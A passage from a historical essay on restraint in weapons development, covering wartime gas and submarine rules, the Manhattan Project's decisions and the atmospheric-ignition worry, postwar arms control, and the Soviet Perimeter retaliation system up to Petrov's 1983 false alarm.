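Some historians emphasise lack of preparation, which Edward Spiers calls a principal reason why the main belligerents did not use gas. Schmidt disputes this. The explanation is partly convincing for Britain in 1940 but much less so for 1944, by which time Britain had produced about 40,000 tons of chemical agents and its planners objected that gas would be a poor use of aircraft. Schmidt claims that unreadiness would never have stopped the Allies if the military situation had required gas. This is hard to prove because that situation never arose, but the American submarine campaign supports him. American crews had trained to attack warships, and some believed that other navies could hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. Their torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode,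 and were not reliable until October 1943. The Navy ordered the campaign anyway and learned how to fight it as it went.

In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, compares British and German conduct over gas, submarines and the bombing of cities. He argues that military culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how to win, is a better predictor of which limits broke than treaties or the balance of power. The German navy had come to believe that submarines could win wars, and the Royal Air Force believed the same of bombers. Both pushed against the limits on those weapons. Neither country's army had built its way of fighting around gas.

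The wartime papers often fit Legro's theory. Britain's planners preferred ordinary bombing, and Admiral Ernest King, the American naval chief, thought high explosive more effective than any chemical weapon. The most persistent American advocate of gas ran the Chemical Warfare Service, whose budget had soared but which had little say over strategy. The American submarine force is harder for the theory to explain. Before the war the Navy treated submarines mainly as scouts and skirmishers for the battle fleet, which should have favoured restraint, yet it broke the rules faster than Germany did. A defender of Legro could answer that the Navy had also been planning to blockade Japan for thirty years. But unless the theory predicts beforehand which belief will prevail when a navy holds both, it can explain any outcome.

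The availability of other weapons may matter as much as culture. Commanders who gave up gas could still attack the same targets by other means, but the submarine rules ruled out most of the ways a submarine could disrupt an enemy's trade. Even Marshall argued only that gas would be useful against Japan, while Stark saw no way except submarine attacks on merchant ships to cut off Japan's imports before the American surface fleet could get there.

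## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

The rules on gas and submarines dealt with weapons that armies and navies already had, but in 1939 nobody had an atomic bomb and no treaty mentioned one. The only restraint was the reluctance of a few physicists to publish what they knew, and within about a year some of them were urging governments to act.

### From secrecy to a letter to the president

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could break up an atomic nucleus and release two more, those two could break up two others, and the number of reactions would keep doubling. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war and saw at once that a chain reaction could be used to make a bomb. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Szilard gave his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty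 in 1936 to keep it secret.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered *fission*, the splitting of uranium nuclei, which made a chain reaction much more plausible. Szilard, by then in New York, began asking physicists not to publish. In March 1939 he and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, outvoted the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, who wanted to publish but accepted the result. Secrecy could work only if every laboratory agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and its articles appeared in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission and set up a project in the war office.

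Szilard then turned to Albert Einstein, whose name would get a president's attention. Einstein (1939), in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, told Franklin Roosevelt on 2 August that the situation called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He thought a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, though it could prove too heavy for an aircraft. He asked only for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, a supply of uranium ore, and money for experiments, and did not propose building a bomb. He had little evidence about Germany. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

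Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered Einstein's letter on 11 October, after the outbreak of war had delayed it. Roosevelt set up a committee, which achieved little.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, made a much stronger case for a bomb. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), they told the British government that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a "super-bomb" as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They also warned that wind would spread the radioactive material, so Britain probably could not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

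Frisch and Peierls recommended starting work anyway. They had no information that Germany was building a bomb, and thought it quite possible that nobody there had seen how to do it. But the theory was already in print, a German plant might be too small to attract attention, and no shelter could protect a city's people. "The most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb," they wrote. Preparing the uranium would take months at best, so a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. Frisch later summarized the reasoning: "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious."

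This argument for deterrence depended on there being a German bomb to deter. Frisch and Peierls had also greatly underestimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that would explode. They calculated about 600 grams, but Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms. The error made it seem that a rival could build a bomb quickly and in secret, so the German threat seemed closer than it was.

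The British committee that studied their idea reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. It put the cost of a plant at $20 million, less than a fortieth of what the American uranium plants eventually cost. The head of the American committee filed the report away, and his scientists did not see it until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Roosevelt approved a larger effort that October, before the United States entered the war. Heavy spending began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge of what became the Manhattan Project.

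At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people. Its total cost of $1.83 billion equaled only nine days of American war spending, so the government had no urgent financial reason to reconsider. Roosevelt also kept policy questions to a small group. His science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told the physicists to help make the bomb and not to discuss what to do with it. Ord calls this a large mistake because the scientists were doing much of the most careful thinking about the bomb's consequences, while the politicians were spending little time on it.

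### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, under Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Teller pointed out that a fission bomb would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth, perhaps high enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world.

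Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, who was on holiday there. Compton later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Nautilus, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*). In the terms of the inequality, he thought C was so much larger than D that even avoiding defeat by Hitler could not justify a real chance of ending humanity.

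The physicists then had to work out whether the chance was real. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the calculation as a comparison of how fast the hot gas gains energy and how fast it loses it. The gas gains energy when two nitrogen nuclei collide fast enough to overcome their electrical repulsion and rearrange themselves into magnesium and helium, which releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). It loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the nearby air instead of heating it. A fire can sustain itself only at a temperature where the gain is faster than the loss.

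Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin pessimistically assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they hit each other hard enough, and that each reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV. That is more than 100 billion degrees, whereas a fission bomb heats the air to a few million.

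Their report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first bomb test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculation in 1942, and the physicists had made further estimates during the war. But Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions had then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and wanted it to look safe by comparison, but he was right that data had been missing. Physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not measure the nitrogen reaction until the early 1950s, when they found it less likely than the report had assumed.

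Compton may have set a limit on the acceptable risk. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cannot see how any calculation could have produced such a number, since the 1946 report contains no probabilities. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he probably did give her the number.

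If he did, the limit of three in a million allowed a risk equal to roughly 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion or so people alive in 1945, fewer than the war caused in an average day. Someone who counted only living people might reasonably accept that risk to shorten the war, but someone who also counted everyone who might ever be born would not. Kent estimates that even without counting future generations, the risk of human extinction would have to be below about one in a thousand trillion per year to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety rules.

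Compton and Oppenheimer decided to continue the work before the question of whether a bomb could ignite the air was fully settled, and to estimate the risk along the way. One reason was that only a detonation could ignite the air, and that was three years away. Another was the fear of Germany. If a German bomb could ignite the air just as well as an American one, stopping the American project would not remove the danger.

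By the time of the test in July 1945, the physicists were joking about the bomb igniting the atmosphere, which suggests that few of them still took the idea seriously. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the project, briefly thought it had happened when the flash lasted longer than he expected. In March 1946, when the public was worried about planned tests at sea, Bethe (1946) described the concern as "very well taken" before answering it. In 1982 he said of Teller's idea, "I didn't believe it from the first minute."

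Ord credits the physicists with checking but doubts that they checked well enough. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people judging whether the bomb was safe also wanted it. He suggests that a separate team could have argued the case for stopping. He also cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times its predicted force. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing, but it supplied much of the energy. The comparison is not exact, because the ignition estimates deliberately exaggerated the danger and still left a wide margin at the temperatures a bomb could reach. But the designers of Castle Bravo had overlooked a reaction, and a margin calculated for one reaction gives no protection against another that nobody has considered. The 1946 report includes this caveat, mentioning a distant possibility of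 some more complicated kind of burning.

Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and had not received a final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the earth into a star, but also joked about it. The German programme stopped for other reasons.

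### Germany's decision in 1942

The German project was serious at first. By July 1940 its physicists had worked out that a reactor could produce a new element, now called plutonium, that would also explode. In the spring of 1942, three months before the Americans, they showed that an experimental reactor was producing more neutrons than they put into it. The Deutsches Museum in Munich considers the German and American projects comparable until that summer.

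In June 1942 Speer met the physicists to look for new weapons. Heisenberg was sceptical about a bomb, and Germany abandoned the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. The physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war German leaders then imagined, and arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. Reactor research continued on what Heisenberg later called "a modest scale". The Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque notes that the Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction and had no way to enrich uranium.

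Speer recalled that the physicists "didn't want to put much into it". Whether any of them held back for moral reasons is still disputed, and after the war they had good reason to suggest that they had. Much of the failure has simpler explanations. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933 had emigrated. Those who remained wrongly concluded from their measurements that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor, and relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, so lack of industry was not the main obstacle.

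The Allies did not know about the decision. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls had suggested looking for evidence by finding out who was buying uranium and where the German expert on separating isotopes was working. Ord finds it surprising how little spying on the German project followed. Lacking information, American physicists began to worry in late 1942 that Germany might have had a reactor for years and could be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of them were working out which isotopes would poison people best, so that the United States could do the same. They dropped the idea after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try it.

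The Allies got their answer from Alsos, a mission that followed their armies through Europe. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, examined the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. The Nuclear Museum also dates his conclusion to that month. Germany had given up on a bomb more than two years earlier, and the first American test was still eight months away.

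### Joseph Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, resigned at the end of 1944. He is the only scientist known to have left the project because Germany was no longer a threat. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that he had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. By late 1944 it was clear that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. He reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, his fear that Germany would build one first was "groundless". Then he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and "the whole purpose" of his being at Los Alamos was gone.

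Rotblat also recalled hearing Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. He published this account forty years later, but his departure is documented and fits the reasons he gave. Security officers accused him of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union. They let him leave on condition that he did not discuss his reasons with colleagues, so other scientists heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

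Rotblat listed the reasons that others had given for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and those who gave it thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped when the German threat disappeared, but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat thought that all of these people belonged to the minority who had considered the question at all, and that most were content to let somebody else decide.

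The project no longer depended on the fear of Germany that had been necessary to start it. Its purpose had changed, and no one had needed to defend the change. Nobody in Washington expected Japan to defeat the United States, and Japan was not about to build a bomb. But the government had already built most of the factories, and the scientists had spent years on a problem that was nearly solved.

### The Franck Report, the poll and the petition

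Opposition was strongest in Chicago, where most of the work was finished by 1945 and people had time to think. Seven scientists there, led by the German refugee James Franck and including Szilard, signed a report on 11 June 1945. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because the basic science was widely known and Soviet physicists could repeat the work. They thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up. They saw an international agreement as the best hope, but it required trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. They therefore proposed to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

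Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the war secretary, and left it with an assistant. On 1 June, a committee advising Stimson had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Four senior physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, considered a demonstration and reported on 16 June that they could think of none likely to end the war.

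On 12 July the Chicago laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists on how to use the bomb.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
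| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

The poll is hard to interpret because its most popular option, a "military demonstration", was ambiguous. It could have meant exploding a bomb over an empty stretch of Japan, dropping one on a naval base, or even something close to what happened at Hiroshima. Compton told Washington that this option was the favourite and that he agreed with it. The poll does show that 85 percent of the scientists wanted something other than immediate use in the most effective way, and that only 13 percent wanted to rule out military use during the war.

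Szilard's petition to President Harry Truman, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures including his own. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and to consider the danger of an arms race before deciding. The petition never reached him. Ord writes that it went through James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who opposed it. The more common account is that Groves held it until 1 August. By then General Thomas Handy, who had rejected the proposal to use gas on Japan, had signed the order to drop atomic bombs.

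The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. The first bomb had killed about 140,000 people by the end of the year, and the second about 60 percent as many. The main argument for using them was that an invasion of Japan would kill more people. According to Szilard, Byrnes also told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

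That same summer, Marshall's proposal to use gas on Japanese troops conflicted with a public pledge by Roosevelt and a treaty that most of the world had accepted. But there was no pledge about atomic bombs, because hardly anyone knew they existed. Secrecy had begun as Szilard's way of restraining the technology, but by 1945 it was preventing the public debate that might have led to restraint.

### Haydn Belfield on mistaken races

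Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks to humanity's survival, argues that the Manhattan Project scientists believed they were in a race but had no serious competitor. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no bomb programmes on anything like the American scale during the war. The project did not deter Hitler from using a bomb, because he had none. Its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world earlier, perhaps by a decade, since a peacetime Congress would have been much less willing to pay for them. It also created secrets for Soviet spies to steal. Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

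Belfield's second case is the missile gap of the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, describes it in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, and possibly sooner. Ellsberg was working seventy hours a week to prevent a surprise attack. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

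The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". When the real number turned out to be four, Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviet Union had not taken its one brief chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. This cast doubt on the belief that the Soviet Union was bent on conquest as Hitler had been. But, as in late 1944, the discovery that there was no race came too late to stop the programme that fear of a race had justified, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles in service.

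This argument is hard to apply to the bomb because nobody in 1941 could safely have assumed that Germany would not build one. Germans had discovered fission, and Heisenberg was among the best physicists in the world. According to the Nuclear Museum, many Allied scientists thought that Germany might be two years ahead and, without definite evidence to the contrary, assumed that it was putting its full industrial strength into the effort. Even a low probability of a German bomb would have mattered. If there was a one in ten chance that Germany would be the only country with a bomb, and that meant near-certain defeat, an Allied bomb that cancelled the advantage would reduce the chance of defeat by almost 0.1. That is as large as the benefit in the first example of the inequality.

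Belfield largely accepts this. He thinks the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, and the essay on arms races in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says they were "surely right" to lead the effort in 1942. But he argues that better intelligence could have corrected the mistake. Ord is less sure. Accurate news from Germany before 1942 would have shown an active programme with official support, and would probably have made the Americans hurry. If Germany had learned how much the Americans were doing, it would very likely have expanded its own project. Each country's research was a reason for the other's. Heisenberg was already using the probable American effort to argue for continuing German research, and Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on the bomb without credible reports of a German project.

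So the argument is weak for 1940 and 1941, when the decision to start was reasonable, and much stronger for the end of 1944. By then the Allies had intelligence that their rival was not racing, but it made almost no difference. Such intelligence can prevent a mistaken race only if somebody has decided beforehand how to respond to it. Nobody had done this for the Manhattan Project, and the one man who had decided for himself had to leave quietly.

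### International control and the Soviet bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued in 1944 that the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but Churchill rejected the idea. Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets that Churchill wanted to keep, so telling Stalin would have revealed little. Stalin distrusted his allies so much, however, that telling him might not have helped much.

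After the war the US government tried a more formal approach. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran the government's dams and power stations in the Tennessee valley, published a plan that drew many of its ideas from Oppenheimer. A country makes fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs by much the same steps, so an inspector visiting a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. The group therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any country found operating its own mine or enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have plants on theirs,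 and perhaps a year's warning before that government could build its first bombs.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would hand over its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and discuss controls afterwards.

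Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly making some. Promises about the later stages were also hard to believe because either side might have reason to break them when the time came, a problem known as time inconsistency. The United States made matters worse by testing two atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific, in July 1946, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect.

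Historians differ over whether any version could have succeeded. Some emphasise half-hearted American support for international control, and others emphasise Stalin's distrust. The second explanation seems stronger, because Stalin greatly expanded his bomb programme immediately after Hiroshima and showed no willingness to stop. But Baruch's terms let him refuse without much embarrassment.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely copied from the one dropped on Nagasaki. Most American officials, who had earlier overestimated Germany's progress, had thought 1953 was the earliest likely date, according to Houghton, a historian of wartime intelligence. The Franck Report's forecast of three or four years was more accurate, even though it was written without knowledge of the Soviet spies. Ord estimates that the spies sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years.

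The Soviet test led the United States to override caution again. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer unanimously recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead. This time the rival was in fact working on the same weapon. Oppenheimer later said that his moral objections had become firm when he realised that "we would use any weapon we had".

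### Limits since 1949

The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 170 in 1949. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet, and the Soviet Union had built a system intended to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead. The first important limits came after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both governments. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 barred most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and committed those that had them to negotiate on disarmament. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to cap their missile launchers and restrict their defences against missiles.

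Real reductions began only with the treaties of 1987 and 1991, as the Cold War was ending. About 12,200 warheads remained in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and Russia and the United States owned almost 90 percent of them. The total has fallen by more than four fifths from its peak, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the reversal is only partial, since none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them, and China's arsenal has grown to at least 600 warheads.

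Washington and Moscow have meanwhile withdrawn from or suspended their arms control agreements. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and, accusing Russia of violations, the 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles in 2019. The last agreement, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

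New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but Donald Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said Russia would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did. The two countries had not inspected each other's bases since the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. Satellite images show how many missile silos there are, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

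## The Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation

Arms control agreements limited how many missiles the superpowers could deploy, but did not restrict how either government decided to launch them. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began work on Perimeter, a system to launch its surviving missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Perimeter went on duty in 1985, although the superpowers were not at war.

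Western writers often call the Soviet retaliation system the Dead Hand, which suggests a machine that decides by itself to retaliate. Soviet engineers did design such a machine, but most of the evidence indicates that their superiors refused to build it. Instead, fear appears to have led the Soviet Union to automate much of the process while leaving the last decision to a few officers in a bunker.

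### Fear of a strike on Moscow

A country can deter an attack only if somebody will be alive to order a reply. Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev onwards feared "decapitation", an American missile strike that might kill them all within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, on David E. Hoffman's website. Hoffman is an American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War.

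The danger seemed to grow when the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Communist Party's defence department, later said that these missiles could not reach most Soviet missile sites, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. The official American figure for their range put Moscow slightly out of reach. Kataev's department treated the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. His account appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews with Soviet officers and officials produced for the Pentagon.

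The American analyst Bruce Blair (1993), who revealed the system in the New York Times, dated its design to the 1970s, so the Pershing II cannot be the reason the work began. By then, missiles from American submarines could already reach Soviet targets faster than missiles launched from the United States.

Soviet officials disagreed about how close war was. From 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, quoted in History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. General Gelii Batenin told Hines and colleagues that he could not recall a tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, said war "was not considered imminent".

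The fear had some basis, because American war plans consistently included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Such a plan did not imply an intention to attack without provocation, but Soviet planners could hardly rely on the Americans to judge correctly whether an attack was coming.

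### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the procedure for enabling them to do so. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the General Staff would set up a conference call, probably including the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a *preliminary command*, which opened the channels for a launch order without ordering a launch. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate.

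Perimeter was for the case in which those explosions killed everyone on the call. Podvig's account, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* and a book extract in Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* together give these steps:

1. The leaders activated the system in a crisis. In Podvig's account, the preliminary command did this by authorising a reserve command post to act.
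2. Sensors searched for the ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions.
3. If they found these signs, the system tested its links to the General Staff. If the links worked, it did nothing more.
4. If the links were dead, the decision passed to a duty crew in an underground bunker. Hoffman puts their number at three.
5. If the crew decided to retaliate, they launched command rockets, which transmitted launch orders directly to the surviving missiles.

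The officers in the bunker would have been fairly junior, with no contact with the outside world. Podvig says nobody outside the system knows how much freedom they had to refuse.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like an ordinary test, but Blair later identified them as an exercise of this system.

### The rejected automatic version

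Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his staff had designed a trigger to launch the command rockets without a crew. His director and Oleg Baklanov, a senior official responsible for the missile industry, approved the design. Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and nobody built it. Surikov did not give Korobushin's reasons, but General Andrian Danilevich, who advised Akhromeev on strategy, told Hines and colleagues that the General Staff had dropped the idea because "it can cause accidental nuclear war".

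A 1985 memo supports them. In it Oleg Belyakov, who ran the party's Military Industry Department, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Podvig (2006), who published the memo in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, concludes that the Soviet Union never built such a system. The memo is better evidence than memories collected years later because it dates from the time, and Belyakov would hardly have complained about the neglect of something already in service. It also fits Surikov's account, in which missile industry officials wanted the automatic version and the General Staff, which would have had to rely on it, did not.

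Korobushin's own testimony is harder to reconcile with Surikov's account. In December 1992, nine months before Surikov named him as the man who had stopped the trigger, Korobushin told the same interviewer that a system was "in place" to launch every remaining missile automatically if all the leaders and command centres were gone. Light, radioactivity and pressure would set it off, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button". He added that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. Burr and Savranskaya report that several interviewees gave similar accounts, and Blair also described the system as automatic.

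Some of the disagreement may come from confusing an automatic launch with an automatic decision to launch. Once a command rocket was in the air, it could launch missiles without any action by the crews at their bases, but somebody still had to decide to launch the command rocket. Podvig thinks Blair mixed up the two. Danilevich seems to have done so as well, since he described seismic sensors and an "automatic" launch but said in the same interview that the automatic idea had been dropped. The confusion does not explain Korobushin's account, because he was clearly describing an automatic decision. The Soviet Union may have built a trigger that it never switched on, though Belyakov's memo makes that unlikely, at least before 1985.

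The accounts that describe a crew in the bunker are not fully independent, because many of their details come from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter from 1984 and had visited its bunkers. Yarynich gave information to Blair and Hoffman and was the main source for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009). Podvig relies on Yarynich's book for much of the launch procedure. Yarynich knew the system firsthand and took a personal risk by discussing it, but any mistake he made would appear in much of the Western literature. Surikov's interview and Belyakov's memo are valuable partly because they do not depend on him.

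### Did Perimeter make an early launch less likely?

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which made it useless for deterring the United States. Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich called this "utter stupidity". Belyakov had seen the problem too, and his memo mentioned notifying the enemy when the automatic system was on.

The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that it was. In a passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Zheleznyakov says the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who received an unclear warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that the Soviet Union could still retaliate if the attack was real.

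A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, and s the chance that the country can still retaliate if its leader waits. Suppose the leader thinks that losing the ability to retaliate would be exactly as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching at once then looks better only if

p · (1 − s) > 1 − p

If waiting would certainly destroy the ability to retaliate (s = 0), the leader launches whenever the alarm is more likely to be real than false. If Perimeter raises the chance of still being able to retaliate to 90 percent (s = 0.9), the leader launches only if the alarm is at least 91 percent likely to be real. A leader who was 70 percent sure would launch in the first case and wait in the second.

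Podvig's research gives the argument some support. He writes that Soviet forces were not under "use them or lose them" pressure, because their commanders planned to retaliate with whatever survived. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Other witnesses contradict this. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their forces could survive an attack and reply effectively, and so preferred to strike first. Korobushin said the main aim was to be able to launch as soon as American launches were detected, and that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. If they were right, the prospect of retaliating later had not removed the pressure to launch early.

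The argument is also stronger for the crewed version of Perimeter than for the automatic one. Both would reassure a leader that retaliation was possible, but without a crew, a sensor error could start the war that the leader was trying to avoid by waiting. Even with a crew, activating the system in a crisis would give junior officers authority to launch just when communications were most likely to fail.

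### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when its computers reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that tension was already high because the United States was preparing to deploy the Pershing II and NATO was organising a military exercise.

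The computers had sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but could not see any missiles in the satellite's images. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, and did not believe the United States would start one with so few missiles. He also had doubts about the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier. Investigators reportedly found that its software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

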